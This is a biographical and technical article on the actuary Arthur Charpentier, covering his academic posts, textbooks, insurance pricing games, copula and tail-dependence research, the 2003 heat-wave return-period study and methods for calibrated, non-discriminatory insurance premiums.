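# Arthur Charpentier: career and work in actuarial science, machine learning and insurance fairness

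## Training, university posts and textbooks

Arthur Charpentier is a French actuary and mathematician who works on the statistics of insurance. He is a full professor in the mathematics department of the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM). According to *Fairness of predictive models*, the SCOR Foundation's page on a research project he leads with its support, he is also a full professor at the Université de Rennes in France. He first studied the mathematics of risks that occur together, and later turned to machine learning and the question of which differences between customers an insurer may use to set prices. He spent 2025-2026 on sabbatical at Kyoto University and has been an editor of the *European Actuarial Journal* since 2025.

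### What an actuary estimates

An actuary estimates what uncertain future events will cost and how much money an insurer must collect or set aside to pay for them. Life actuaries deal with death and survival. Charpentier has worked mainly on non-life insurance, which covers cars, homes, businesses, liability to other people and damage from natural catastrophes. A non-life insurer sets the price of a contract before it knows what the contract will cost, which it learns over the following year or sometimes over many years.

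The calculation starts from the pure premium, which is the expected cost of a policyholder's claims over the contract, before expenses and profit. Actuaries usually split it into how often claims happen and how much each one costs. If N is the number of claims, Y the cost of a single claim and S the total, then, provided that the size of claims does not depend on their number,

E[S] = E[N] × E[Y].

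If 10,000 drivers made 700 claims last year and the average claim cost €2,000, the frequency is 0.07 claims per driver and the pure premium is 0.07 × €2,000 = €140.

That figure describes the average driver, but drivers differ, so the actuary relates past claims to characteristics such as age, type of car and place of residence. The standard tool is the generalised linear model (GLM), a form of regression suited to counts and costs. Usually, each characteristic multiplies the premium by a factor. If the reference driver's pure premium is €100 and the factors are 1.8 for youth and 1.2 for city driving, a young city driver's pure premium is 100 × 1.8 × 1.2 = €216. If youth matters more in the city than in the countryside, the model will not capture this unless the actuary suspects it and adds a term for that combination.

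A monopolist could charge everyone €140. But if a rival offers careful drivers €100, they leave, and the insurer with the flat price keeps the customers who cost it more than they pay. Each insurer therefore divides its customers more finely because the others do.

### Between France and Montréal

In 1999 Charpentier took two master's degrees in Paris, one in actuarial science at ENSAE, the French national school of statistics and economics, and one in mathematical economics at the Université Paris Dauphine. He received a doctorate in applied mathematics from KU Leuven in Belgium in 2006, for work on dependence between risks. He is also a Fellow of the French Institute of Actuaries. According to *Duties*, the list of posts on his website Freakonometrics, he directed ENSAE's finance and actuarial programme from 2002 to 2007.

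From 2006 to 2010 he was a lecturer at the Université de Rennes 1, where he co-directed the master's programme in statistics and econometrics from 2007. He was then a professor at UQAM in Canada from 2010 to 2014. He returned to Rennes in 2014 but still had a grant from the Canadian research council NSERC for a project called "Multivariate Risks", which ran from 2012 to 2017. In 2016 he obtained his habilitation, the French qualification for supervising doctoral students, at Rennes.

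Charpentier's second move to Montréal is harder to date exactly. The title slide of his *Actuariat de l'Assurance Non-Vie # 9* (2017), from a course he taught at ENSAE in 2017/18, still lists him at Rennes. He resumed duties at UQAM in 2018, sitting on the committee that supervised the bachelor's programme in actuarial science and on the science faculty's research committee. By November 2019, the French statistical society was announcing a seminar by him in SFdS's *Information du groupe BFA* (2019), which described him as a UQAM professor who would be in Paris for three days. Institut Louis Bachelier's *CHARPENTIER Arthur*, a profile built from the affiliations on his publications, lists him at UQAM without a break from 2012 to 2020 and at the French research centre CREST from 2005 to 2019. His own list of posts is a better guide, because the dates in such profiles show when articles appeared,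 which may be long after he moved.

After returning to Montréal, Charpentier joined the editorial board of the *ASTIN Bulletin*, a leading actuarial journal, in 2018. He was a senior editor of the *Journal of Risk and Insurance* from 2022 to 2025.

### Two textbooks and an open notebook

*Mathématiques de l'assurance non-vie*, which Charpentier wrote with the Belgian actuary Michel Denuit, is a two-volume course in French. The 2004 volume covers the theory of risk, explaining what a premium is, how to judge whether one risk is worse than another, and how an insurer can be ruined. The 2005 volume covers pricing and reserving (estimating what an insurer still owes on accidents that have already happened). The course suits students who are comfortable with probability, or practitioners who want to know why the formulas they use every day are correct.

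Charpentier was still teaching from the 2005 volume more than a decade later. His *Actuariat de l'Assurance Non-Vie # 7* (2017), slides from the same ENSAE course, refers students to chapter 11 for modelling individual claim costs. Directly below the reference, a few lines of code in R, a free programming language for statistics, load one file of claims and one of contracts so that students can try the theory on data.

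Charpentier edited *Computational Actuarial Science with R* (2014), which has chapters by specialists on statistical methods, life insurance, finance and non-life insurance. It best suits readers who already know roughly what a mortality table or a claims reserve is and want to compute one. Statisticians who have never worked for an insurer can also use it to see what actuaries do with familiar tools. A book on discrimination in insurance followed in 2024, and one on the pricing of climate risk in 2026.

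Between books, Charpentier wrote many shorter pieces on his blog, Freakonometrics. He describes it as an open lab-notebook experiment on the page for a July 2016 podcast interview, Economic Rockstar's *Arthur Charpentier on Freakonometrics, Machine Learning and Big Data*. Much of the blog grew out of lectures. In March 2014, for example, he followed a Monday class at UQAM on seasonal time series with a post that worked on the same problem in R, using traffic counts on French roads (*Articles by arthur charpentier*).

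The blog has a serial number like a journal's, and its posts can carry the permanent identifiers that scholars use to cite articles. One such post, Charpentier's *Talk at University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign* (2022), announces a lecture on fairness and discrimination in actuarial pricing and links to the slides. His subjects had changed considerably by then. The publication list on Freakonometrics includes a 2009 test, with David Causeur, of whether more babies are born at full moon, and a 2018 study, with Baptiste Coulmont, of how many people share their name with someone else. Papers on fairness, calibration and the explanation of algorithms make up much of the list from 2022 onwards.

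### From regression to machine learning

From 2015 to 2018, Charpentier directed Data Science for Actuaries, a continuing-education programme of the French Institute of Actuaries. Its students had priced contracts with generalized linear models (GLMs) for years and wanted to know what newer algorithms could add.

An insurer that records 30 characteristics of each customer has 435 pairs of characteristics that might interact, more than any actuary will examine by hand. In the ninth session of his 2017/18 course, Charpentier addressed such problems under the headings of high dimension, the choice of variables and the choice of models. Gradient boosting, one of the machine-learning methods that actuaries adopted, builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees capture interactions that nobody specified in advance, but the actuary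 no longer has a short table of factors that a colleague or regulator can read line by line.

From 2015 to 2018, Charpentier also led the research chair ACTINFO with the mathematician Romuald Élie, then at the Université Paris-Est. The Institut Louis Bachelier, a French network for research in finance, housed the chair, and the insurance group Covéa was a partner. The chair, whose full title refers to new actuarial uses of information, mainly studied what happens to insurance when insurers know more about each customer.

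Charpentier and Élie (2016), in *Tarification en assurance dans un contexte concurrentiel*, gave that problem a compact mathematical form. Let S be a policyholder's claims over the year, Ω everything that determines that person's risk, and X the part of Ω that the insurer can observe. The insurer charges E[S|X], the expected claims given what it sees. The total variance of claims then divides between the two parties:

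Var(S) = E[Var(S|X)] + Var(E[S|X]).

Policyholders bear Var(E[S|X]), the variation in premiums from one person to another. The insurer bears E[Var(S|X)], and this share has two ingredients:

E[Var(S|X)] = E[Var(S|Ω)] + E[Var(E[S|Ω]|X)].

The quantity E[Var(S|Ω)] is plain luck, which remains even when the insurer knows everything about a person's risk, and which evens out over a large pool. Charpentier and Élie label it *mutualisation*. The remaining quantity measures real differences in risk that the insurer cannot see, and they label it *solidarité*. (Solidarity usually means a deliberate sharing of costs between people of different risk. Here people share because the insurer cannot tell them apart.)

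For example, an insurer may have two equally large groups of customers, one with expected claims of €100 per person and the other €300. If it cannot distinguish them, it charges everyone €200, and the low risks pay €100 towards the high risks. If it learns to distinguish them, it charges €100 and €300. This moves the variance between the groups, 100² = 10,000, from the insurer to the policyholders, but does not change the likelihood or uncertainty of individual accidents.

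Customers also react to prices, and the two men studied one such reaction with Arthur David. Under a *bonus-malus* system, a driver who claims loses part of a discount in later years, so it can be rational to pay for a small dent oneself. Their paper, listed on Freakonometrics under 2017, derives the loss below which a rational driver does not claim and gives an algorithm for computing it. An insurer that estimates claim frequency from such drivers' records undercounts accidents, because some are never reported.

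### The pricing games

The formulas describe one insurer. To see what happens when several models compete, Charpentier ran a series of actuarial pricing games between 2015 and 2021, jointly with Imperial College London. In *Insurance*, the abstract of a seminar talk, he described real actuaries playing in an artificial market.

Entry to the third round, which Freakonometrics announced in *Third Actuarial Pricing Game*, was simple. Every team received the same three datasets: a list of contracts and a list of claims from a past year, for training a model, and a list of contracts without claims, for which the team submitted premiums. Students and practitioners could enter in teams of any size. The organisers then compared the premiums, let simulated customers choose among them, and recorded which contracts each team won and what those contracts cost.

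Charpentier and Élie presented the results of one round in Paris in June 2016. To illustrate the market they showed six insurers' premiums for four policyholders:

| Policyholder | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 787.93 | 706.97 | 1,032.62 | 907.64 | 822.58 | 603.83 |
| 2 | 170.04 | 197.81 | 285.99 | 212.71 | 177.87 | 265.13 |
| 3 | 473.15 | 447.58 | 343.64 | 410.76 | 414.23 | 425.23 |
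| 4 | 337.98 | 336.20 | 468.45 | 339.33 | 383.55 | 672.91 |

The insurers' offers differ widely. The highest is 38 per cent above the lowest for policyholder 3 and twice the lowest for policyholder 4. No insurer is consistently expensive. C charges the most for policyholders 1 and 2 but the least for policyholder 3, while F is the cheapest for policyholder 1 and by far the most expensive for policyholder 4. These differences are hard to reconcile with the idea that the pure premium is a fact about a person that a competent actuary can simply find.

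Which insurers win depends on how customers choose, and Charpentier and Élie considered three rules. If everyone takes the cheapest offer, F, A, C and B win one customer each, and D and E win nobody. If each customer chooses at random among the three cheapest offers, A and B can each expect one customer, D and E two-thirds of a customer each, and C and F a third each. D and E do better under this rule because their offers are often close to the cheapest, though never the cheapest. The third rule adds inertia. Each customer starts with an insurer drawn at random, stays if that insurer is among the three cheapest, and otherwise picks at random among four. In the full game, the numbers of contracts won spread over a scale of roughly 1,000 to 6,000 under the three-cheapest rule and roughly 2,000 to 5,000 with inertia, so loyalty made the distribution of contracts more even.

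The market as a whole lost a great deal of money. Under the three-cheapest rule, the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums, was about 154 per cent, so insurers paid out about €154 for every €100 they collected. Customers' choices explain some of this loss. The organisers had scaled all tariffs to the same average, but customers pick low offers, so an insurer wins most often where it has charged too little. In the four rows above, the three cheapest offers average about 14 per cent less than all six, and a cut of that size would raise a loss ratio of 100 per cent to about 116. Four policyholders are too few for a firm conclusion, but the comparison suggests that customers' preference for low offers doesn't explain the whole loss. Perhaps premiums were also too low in general for the claims that arrived.

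The players used a wide range of methods. One actuary at a French mutual insurer used GLMs, divided age into four classes, crossed it with occupation and smoothed the results by hand in Excel. Another entry came from commercial pricing software and left out claims above 15,000. Two actuaries, one of them a student on Charpentier's data science programme, used XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting program, and both had to correct the negative premiums it produced. One player charged everybody the same price. The closing chart plots thirteen players on scales that run from 5 to 11 per cent for market share and from 100 to 220 per cent for the loss ratio. No player dominated the market, and the differences in loss ratio mattered much more than the differences in market share. Charpentier and Élie declared no winning method. They concluded that the behaviour of competing models is hard to predict,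 and noted that they had no results yet on whether prices converge or on players who take their rivals' prices into account.

In later rounds, Charpentier moved to a dynamic version of the pricing game. The last edition grew into a global contest, which the Casualty Actuarial Society advertised to its members in *Actuarial Organizations Launch a Global Data Science Competition*. Imperial College London and UQAM organised it with actuarial bodies from several countries. It had a simulated market built on real historical motor insurance data, a companion contest in predicting losses, and $12,000 in prizes across the two. Ordinary data science competitions rank entries by a fixed measure of error, which each team can compute on its own. The runner-up, in *2nd place solution*, liked the pricing game because it had no such measure, so a team needed the other teams' prices to find out how good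 its model was.

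## Doctoral and later work on risks that occur together

In the summary of his doctoral thesis, *Dependency and boundary results, some applications in finance and insurance* (2006), Charpentier named two cases of risks that occur together. A reinsurer, which insures other insurers, can survive a bad year on one contract but can fail when a single storm triggers hundreds of contracts that had looked unrelated. An investor in risky bonds has the same problem when one bankruptcy leads to others.

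Dependence matters even for a single claim. In the slides for his thesis defence, Charpentier (2006), in *Dépendance et résultats limites, quelques applications en finance et assurance*, considered a treaty under which a reinsurer pays the part of a loss X above a threshold d, plus the same proportion of the lawyers' and experts' fees Y:

payment = (X − d) + Y × (X − d)/X, if X > d.

With a threshold of €1 million, a loss of €4 million and fees of €400,000, the reinsurer pays €3 million plus three-quarters of the fees, for a total of €3.3 million. The treaty's pure premium depends on how often high fees accompany high losses, so an actuary can't compute it from the separate distributions of losses and fees alone.

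Linear correlation, the usual measure of association, is a poor guide here because it sums up the whole relation between two risks in one number, based mostly on data from ordinary days. Two pairs of risks can have the same correlation even when only one pair collapses together. Marshal and Naldi, in a chapter for a 2003 guide to credit derivatives, reported that share prices make large moves together more often than correlation-based models predict. This is a problem for pricing defaults with such models, since defaults are themselves extreme events.

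### Copulas and tail dependence

A copula separates the behaviour of each risk from the relation between them. Let F and G be the distribution functions of two risks X and Y, so that F(x) is the probability that X is at most x. The copula is the function C for which

C(F(x), G(y)) = P(X ≤ x, Y ≤ y).

The mathematician Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every pair of risks has such a function, and only one if both distributions are continuous. In effect, C describes how the ranks U = F(X) and V = G(Y) vary together. These ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 whatever the original units. An actuary can therefore model storm losses in each of two countries, then choose the link between them separately.

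Suppose that ranks near 0 are the worst outcomes, as with the value of a bond. (For insurance claims, where the worst outcomes are the largest, the same formulas apply to 1 − U and 1 − V.) Lower tail dependence is then

λ = lim C(u, u)/u as u falls to 0.

The ratio C(u, u)/u is the probability that one risk falls in the worst fraction u of its outcomes, given that the other risk does the same. For independent risks, C(u, u) = u², so the ratio equals u and its limit is zero as u approaches zero.

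The Clayton copula, named after the statistician David Clayton, behaves differently:

C(u, v) = (u^−θ + v^−θ − 1)^(−1/θ), with θ > 0.

Take θ = 1 and two events that each have a probability of 1 per cent. They occur together with probability 1/(100 + 100 − 1) = 1/199, or about 0.5 per cent, against 0.01 per cent under independence. Joint disaster is about fifty times as likely, although neither risk has become any worse on its own. For general θ,

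C(u, u)/u = (2 − u^θ)^(−1/θ),

which tends to 2^(−1/θ), or 0.5 when θ = 1.

It is instructive to set this beside the Gaussian copula, the dependence found in the multivariate normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.5 it has the same Kendall's tau as the Clayton copula with θ = 1, namely one-third. (Kendall's tau is the probability that two random observations rank in the same order on both risks, minus the probability that they rank in opposite orders.) Yet the chance that the second risk is in its worst outcomes, given that the first is, differs greatly:

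| Worst outcomes considered | Independent | Gaussian | Clayton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 53% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 50% |

Under the Gaussian copula, the link between events weakens as they become more extreme, and the tail dependence is zero for any correlation below 1. An analyst who checks only the overall association would see no difference between the last two columns.

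### The thesis of 2006

Jan Beirlant and Michel Denuit, Charpentier's textbook co-author, supervised the thesis. The records differ on the university. The cover sheet from the French archive HAL lists the French-speaking Université Catholique de Louvain, while Charpentier's title slide and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Arthur Charpentier* list the Dutch-speaking Katholieke Universiteit Leuven, a separate university. The title slide places Beirlant at Leuven and Denuit at Louvain, which may explain the discrepancy.

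In his thesis, Charpentier studies how dependence changes once both risks have passed a threshold. Suppose an analyst keeps only the cases in which U is at most r and V is at most s. The ranks of these cases are no longer spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the analyst ranks them again. The copula of the new ranks is called the conditional copula. For most families it differs from the original copula, so a model fitted to all the data may misdescribe the bad cases.

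The Clayton copula does not change at all, and for θ = 1 a few lines of algebra are enough to see why. Write c for C(r, s). Within the group, the probability that U ≤ x and V ≤ y is C(x, y)/c, the probability that U ≤ x is a(x) = C(x, s)/c, and the probability that V ≤ y is b(y) = C(r, y)/c. Since 1/C(x, y) = 1/x + 1/y − 1,

1/a(x) + 1/b(y) − 1 = c(1/x + 1/y + 1/r + 1/s − 2) − 1 = c(1/x + 1/y − 1).

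The last step uses c(1/r + 1/s − 1) = 1. The right-hand side is c/C(x, y), the reciprocal of the joint probability within the group. The Clayton formula that joins the ranks across all cases therefore also joins the new ranks within the group, whether the group is the worst tenth of cases or the worst thousandth.

Charpentier and Juri (2006), in *Limiting dependence structures for tail events, with applications to credit derivatives*, proved that the Clayton copula is the only absolutely continuous copula, meaning one with a density, that this truncation leaves unchanged for every choice of r and s. Independence counts as its limiting case θ = 0. Perfect dependence, where both ranks are always equal, is also unchanged but has no density. If the two thresholds must be equal, other copulas have the property too. Alessandro Juri worked in credit risk control at the bank UBS.

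They also showed that if the conditional copulas converge as both thresholds fall to zero, the limit must itself be unchanged by truncation. The Clayton family thus has a role in joint extremes somewhat like that of the normal distribution in sums of many small effects. This is useful when data are scarce, because the analyst may need to estimate only θ. But the theorem does not guarantee that a limit exists, and other limits are possible when the two thresholds fall along one prescribed path. There is also no general rule for how far into the tail one must go before the limit is a good approximation.

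Charpentier and Juri applied the theory to credit derivatives, contracts that pay when borrowers default. In a first-to-default basket, the seller of protection collects premiums until the first of several borrowers defaults, then pays out. An early default is worse for the seller, who has collected fewer premiums and must pay sooner.

Charpentier and Juri used a model by Philipp Schönbucher and Dirk Schubert in which each borrower has a default intensity, meaning the rate of default at a given moment, and a copula links the borrowers' default times. If the copula is Clayton with parameter θ, one borrower's default multiplies the other's intensity by 1 + θ. With θ = 1, an intensity of 2 per cent a year jumps to 4 per cent. Mark Davis and Violet Lo had already proposed a contagion model with such a jump. Charpentier and Juri showed that a broad class of starting copulas leads to the same dependence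 in the limit, when both borrowers are assumed to default before a date T and T shrinks to zero. This justifies the jump on grounds other than convenience, but they did not fit the model to default data, and θ still has to be estimated from data.

### From two risks to many

That class of starting copulas is the Archimedean family, which Charpentier studied further with Johan Segers of the Université catholique de Louvain. An Archimedean copula reduces the joint behaviour of any number of risks to one decreasing function φ, its generator:

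C(u₁, …, u_d) = φ⁻¹(φ(u₁) + … + φ(u_d)).

The generator φ(t) = (t^−θ − 1)/θ gives the Clayton copula, a member of the Archimedean family. Practitioners like Archimedean copulas because they are easy to handle, but often choose a generator without knowing what it implies about extremes. In *Tails of Multivariate Archimedean Copulas*, Charpentier and Segers (2009) gave a decision tree that sorts each tail into one of three classes, and calculated the quantities needed to apply it to 23 generators.

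For the lower tail, the user computes θ₀, the limit of −sφ′(s)/φ(s) as s falls to 0. If θ₀ is positive, the tail dependence coefficient λ is 2^(−1/θ₀), and the conditional copula tends to Clayton's with parameter θ₀. If θ₀ is zero, λ is also zero, so the risks are asymptotically independent, and the next branch of the tree depends on φ(0). If φ(0) is finite, the two risks cannot both fall below a certain level, but if it is infinite they can, at a rate that a further index determines.

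The Gumbel copula with parameter 2 belongs to this last class. It has C(u, u) = u^√2 and therefore no lower tail dependence, yet two events that each have a probability of 1 per cent occur together with probability 0.15 per cent, about fifteen times the figure for independence. A risk manager who takes λ = 0 to mean independence would badly underestimate this joint risk at the levels that matter in practice.

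For the upper tail, the tree starts with the slope of the generator at 1. If the slope is negative, as for Clayton, joint extremes in that tail are almost as rare as under independence. A Clayton model of bond values therefore has joint crashes but hardly any joint booms. A slope of zero usually means tail dependence, but a rare boundary case lies between tail dependence and near-independence. None of the 22 generators in the standard list belonged to this case, so Charpentier and Segers added a new one that did.

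Archimedean copulas have an obvious weakness, which is that they treat all risks alike. Three rainfall stations must then have the same dependence between each pair, even if two are neighbours and the third is on another coast. Archimax copulas relax this by replacing the plain sum with a more flexible function ℓ:

C(u₁, …, u_d) = φ⁻¹(ℓ(φ(u₁), …, φ(u_d))).

The function ℓ, called a stable tail dependence function, comes from the theory of joint maxima and can treat each risk differently. The formula gives an Archimedean copula when ℓ is the sum and an extreme-value copula when φ(t) = −log t. Extreme-value copulas describe the largest storms or floods over long periods.

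Philippe Capéraà, Anne-Laure Fougères and Christian Genest introduced two-dimensional Archimax copulas in 2000. Radko Mesiar and Vladimír Jágr proposed an extension to more dimensions and asked when it produces a valid copula. In *Multivariate Archimax copulas* (2014), Charpentier, Fougères, Genest and Johanna Nešlehová showed that it does so whenever the function φ generates an Archimedean copula in that dimension and the function ℓ is a stable tail dependence function. They also showed how to construct random variables with such a copula and worked out how the maxima and minima of those variables behave.

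Others have since applied and extended Archimax copulas. *Inference for Archimax copulas* describes a model with the Clayton generator for monthly rainfall maxima at three stations in Brittany. The model fitted both tails well and showed the unequal dependence that an Archimedean copula rules out. In 2022, Ng, Hasan and Tarokh brought Archimax copulas into machine learning with a method for learning ordinary and extreme outcomes together. In *Clustered Archimax copulas* (2025), Chatelain, Perreault and colleagues, again including Fougères and Nešlehová, let separate groups of variables have their own generators.

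### Estimating the corners

All these families fix the shape of the tails in advance. An analyst can avoid this by estimating the copula density c(u, v), which shows where pairs of ranks concentrate, directly from the data. The standard tool is a kernel estimator, which places a small smooth bump on each observation and adds up the bumps. But the pairs of ranks all lie within a square, and three-quarters of a symmetrical bump centred on a corner falls outside it. The estimator therefore recovers on average only a quarter of the true density at the corners, and half of it along the edges. This is a problem for studying joint extremes, which lie in the corners. Many copula densities also rise to infinity there, even for two normal variables with moderate correlation, which makes them harder to estimate.

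Geenens, Charpentier and Paindaveine (2014), in *Probit transformation for nonparametric kernel estimation of the copula density*, removed the edges. (The journal *Bernoulli* published the article in 2017.) They turned each rank into a normal variable, S = Φ⁻¹(U) and T = Φ⁻¹(V), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The pair (S, T) ranges over the whole plane, which has no boundary. Having estimated its density f there, they returned to the square with

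c(u, v) = f(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v)) / [ϕ(Φ⁻¹(u)) ϕ(Φ⁻¹(v))],

where ϕ is the standard normal density.

Charpentier and co-authors had proposed essentially this estimator in 2007, using an ordinary kernel in the plane, but it did poorly near the boundary, where it was meant to improve the estimates. The division in the formula may explain why. The denominator is about 0.16 at the centre of the square but about 0.0007 where both ranks are 1 per cent, so dividing by it there magnifies any error in f some 1,400 times.

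The improved version uses local likelihood. Around each point, it approximates the logarithm of f by a plane or a quadratic surface, giving nearby observations the most weight. This suits the transformed data because the logarithm of a normal density is quadratic. In simulations, the new estimators performed very well compared with their main competitors. They still depend on observations near the corners, and a small sample may have hardly any there.

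### The heat wave of 2003

Extremes can also depend on each other over time. A hot night does more harm when it follows ten other hot nights. Charpentier treated this in a separate proposition that he defended alongside his thesis, with slides titled *Temporal dependencies for natural events* (2006). He developed it into a working paper, *On the return period of the 2003 heat wave* (Charpentier, 2010), which the journal *Climatic Change* published in 2011.

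The heat wave killed about 30,000 people in western Europe. Its return period is the expected wait until the next comparable event, so it depends on what counts as comparable. Night temperatures had stayed high for unusually long, so Charpentier used daily minimum temperatures in Paris from 1900 to 2004. He considered two definitions of the event, one requiring eleven consecutive days with minimums above 19°C and the other three consecutive days with minimums above 24°C.

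He first removed a warming trend of about 0.025°C a year, and then fitted three models to what remained. The benchmark had normally distributed shocks and a short memory, so that the influence of a warm day soon dies away. Another model kept the short memory but gave the shocks heavier tails, which makes very hot days more likely. The last had normal shocks and a long memory, in which warmth can persist for far longer. For each he ran 10,000 simulations of 300 years, with the warming trend either stopping or continuing. The average waits, in years, were:

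| Event and trend | Short memory, normal shocks | Short memory, heavy tails | Long memory, normal shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days above 19°C, trend stops | 88 | 69 | 53 |
| 11 days above 19°C, trend continues | 79 | 54 | 37 |
| 3 days above 24°C, trend stops | 115 | 59 | 76 |
| 3 days above 24°C, trend continues | 102 | 51 | 64 |

Long memory matters most for the long event, while heavy tails matter most for the short, intense one. The benchmark gives the longest return period in every row. Charpentier writes in the working paper that the normal model underestimates the return period, but his own figures show that it overestimates the return period and so underestimates the danger. He concluded that the event was considerably more likely than press reports of a once-in-a-century disaster suggested. None of his three models combines heavy tails with long memory, and a model with both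 might give even shorter return periods.

He found no sign that the tails or the memory of the detrended series had changed during the century, which supports using old data for the future. A straight-line trend is harder to defend. ClimateChangePost, a website on climate research, summarised a later study of a wider region in which the return time of a summer like 2003 fell in little over a decade, from thousands of years in the late twentieth century to about a hundred. Those figures do not refute his, because they concern a different event and method, but they show how much a return period can change with the climate and with how the event is defined.

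If each eleven-day event cost €1 billion and the trend continued, an insurer's pure premium would be roughly €13 million a year under the benchmark and €27 million under long memory. More simulations would not show which model is right, because they only make each model's results more precise. Observations of other heat waves of this kind could, but the previous record in Paris for such a run of hot days was five, in 1911.

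## Methods for accurate and non-discriminatory premiums

From about 2020, much of Charpentier's work shifted from risks that occur together to the pricing of individual contracts. A premium can be inaccurate because it does not match the cost of insuring the policyholder, or objectionable because it depends on a factor, such as gender, that is legally or ethically unacceptable. Fixing one problem can make the other worse, and Charpentier has worked on both with various co-authors.

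### Premiums that match their costs

In the 1960s, North American actuaries chose premiums so that the total for each class of policyholders equalled that class's past claims. GLMs in their standard form keep this balance automatically, overall and class by class, but boosting and neural networks do not. Charpentier, Denuit and Trufin note in *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (2021) that premiums from these newer methods generally add up to much less than the claims, even on the data used for fitting.

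They trace the shortfall to deviance, the measure of error that the algorithms minimise. One part of deviance falls when premiums follow claims more closely, and the other, for claim counts, falls when total premiums are lower. A very flexible model can follow claims so closely that its deviance is low even though its total premiums are too low.

Raising every premium by the same percentage repairs only the total. Suppose an insurer charges two equally large groups €300 and €500, and they cost €350 and €450. The books balance at an average of €400, yet both prices are wrong. A competitor can win the second group with an offer of €480. The remedy is autocalibration,

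E[Y | π(X)] = π(X),

where Y is a policyholder's cost, X the observed characteristics and π(X) the premium. Policyholders charged the same premium must cost, on average, exactly that premium.

To correct the premiums from any model, the actuary replaces each one with the average claims of the people charged about that amount. For example, if claims average €350 among people charged €300 and €450 among those charged €500, the premiums become €350 and €450. Real premiums take thousands of values, so the actuary averages claims over a window around each one. The correction works if average claims rise with the original premium. In simulations by Charpentier and colleagues, this condition failed when the original model was too crude, such as a plain GLM applied to a risk that first fell and then rose with a driver's characteristic.

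Autocalibration is a modest requirement, since charging everybody €400 in the example would also satisfy it while ignoring a real difference in risk. Charpentier studied a related problem with predicted probabilities in *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough*, a 2024 paper written with Agathe Fernandes Machado, Ewen Gallic and others.

Autocalibration also does not ensure that premiums match average costs within each group. Among people who pay €350, men might cost €400 on average and women €300. Multicalibration adds this requirement. European insurers may not charge men and women differently, so *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) concentrates on groups defined by a permitted rating factor closely tied to gender.

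### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

The obvious way to obey such a ban is to delete gender from the data. But the remaining variables may reveal it, and the result is proxy discrimination. Write m(x, s) for the expected cost of someone with permitted characteristics x and sensitive attribute s. Without s, the most accurate premium is

E[Y | X = x] = Σ P(s | x) m(x, s).

The weights P(s | x) are the probabilities that a person with characteristics x is a man or a woman, so the insurer still prices by gender, which it estimates from x.

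In a hypothetical group of 100 men and 100 women, 80 of the men and 20 of the women drive powerful cars, and the others drive small ones. Men cost the insurer €400 each if they drive a powerful car and €200 if they drive a small one. Women cost €200 and €100. An insurer that ignores gender charges 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 200 = €360 for every powerful car. A woman who drives one therefore pays €160 more than she costs, mostly because 80% of the people who drive powerful cars are men.

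Moriah, Vermet and Charpentier (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing*, measured the effect of removing gender from a pricing model for a real insurer's cover for broken car windows. They used maximal correlation, which captures nonlinear relations and is zero only if premium and gender are independent. It was 32.7 per cent when the model included gender and 29.0 per cent when it did not, so removing gender eliminated only about a ninth of the dependence. This is partly because other variables, in combination, can indicate gender. In one zone, men made up 82 per cent of those with cars worth over €30,000.

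They then tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Dependence on gender | Prediction error (€) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete gender only | 29.0% | 164.2 |
| Also delete four related variables | 18.3% | 170.6 |
| Remove linear correlations with gender | 27.7% | 163.0 |
| Add synthetic drivers to balance the data | 28.1% | 164.9 |
| Equalise the size of errors for men and women | 31.7% | 164.3 |
| Move premiums towards those of similar drivers of the other sex | 29.1% | 164.7 |

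Only the second remedy made much difference. It required dropping four variables (the presence of a second driver and the car's gearbox type, fuel type and price), which raised the error by 3.9 per cent. That increase matters more than its size suggests, because luck causes most of the error in any model of individual claims.

The last remedy's apparent effect depends on how fairness is measured. It cut the summed difference between women's premiums and those of similar men from €17,448 to €603, but did not change the overall dependence on gender. It is also uncertain whether women or men are the higher risk. Moriah and colleagues describe women as the lower risk, but in their test data women's claims averaged about €32 per insured year and men's about €29.

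*A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki, 2022) describes an earlier method, which intervenes while the model is being fitted. (The publication list on Freakonometrics also credits V. Lamprier.) The paper addresses the concern that a car's colour and model, together with the driver's occupation, may reveal gender. In adversarial learning, one neural network computes premiums while an opposing component tries to detect traces of the sensitive attribute in them. Training adjusts the first network to predict claims well and leave few such traces.

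Insurers usually condense data on addresses and vehicles into scores before they fit the final price. Correcting for bias only at that last stage can also discard useful information, so Grari and colleagues trained the scores and the price together. Their method can target demographic parity, under which premiums have the same distribution in every group, or equalized odds, under which the distributions must match only among people with the same actual claims.

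### Charging by rank

With François Hu and Philipp Ratz, Charpentier developed a correction that leaves the original model alone and changes its premiums afterwards. The method, which Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023), in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*, applied to car insurance, starts from a person's rank within their own group. It then looks up what people at that rank pay in every group and charges the average, weighted by the groups' sizes:

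m*(x, s) = Σ p_k F_k⁻¹(F_s(m(x, s))).

Here F_s(m(x, s)) is the person's rank in group s, F_k⁻¹ turns a rank into a premium in group k, and p_k is that group's share of policyholders.

Suppose group A has 60 per cent of the policyholders, with premiums spread evenly from €100 to €300, and group B has 40 per cent, with premiums spread evenly from €200 to €600.

| Rank within the group | A before | B before | Both after |
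|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100 | 200 | 140 |
| Median | 200 | 400 | 280 |
| Highest | 300 | 600 | 420 |

The median premium in both groups becomes 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 400 = €280. The average premium across the portfolio stays at €280. Everyone in B pays less, with reductions ranging from €60 for the lowest premium to €180 for the highest. Everyone in A pays €40 to €120 more to fund these reductions. The order of premiums within each group does not change.

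Matching people by rank is an optimal transport map, because it turns one group's distribution of premiums into the other's with the smallest average squared change. The new common distribution is the Wasserstein barycenter of the groups' original distributions. Chzhen and colleagues and Le Gouic and colleagues had already shown that, of all premiums satisfying demographic parity, the resulting premium has the smallest expected squared error.

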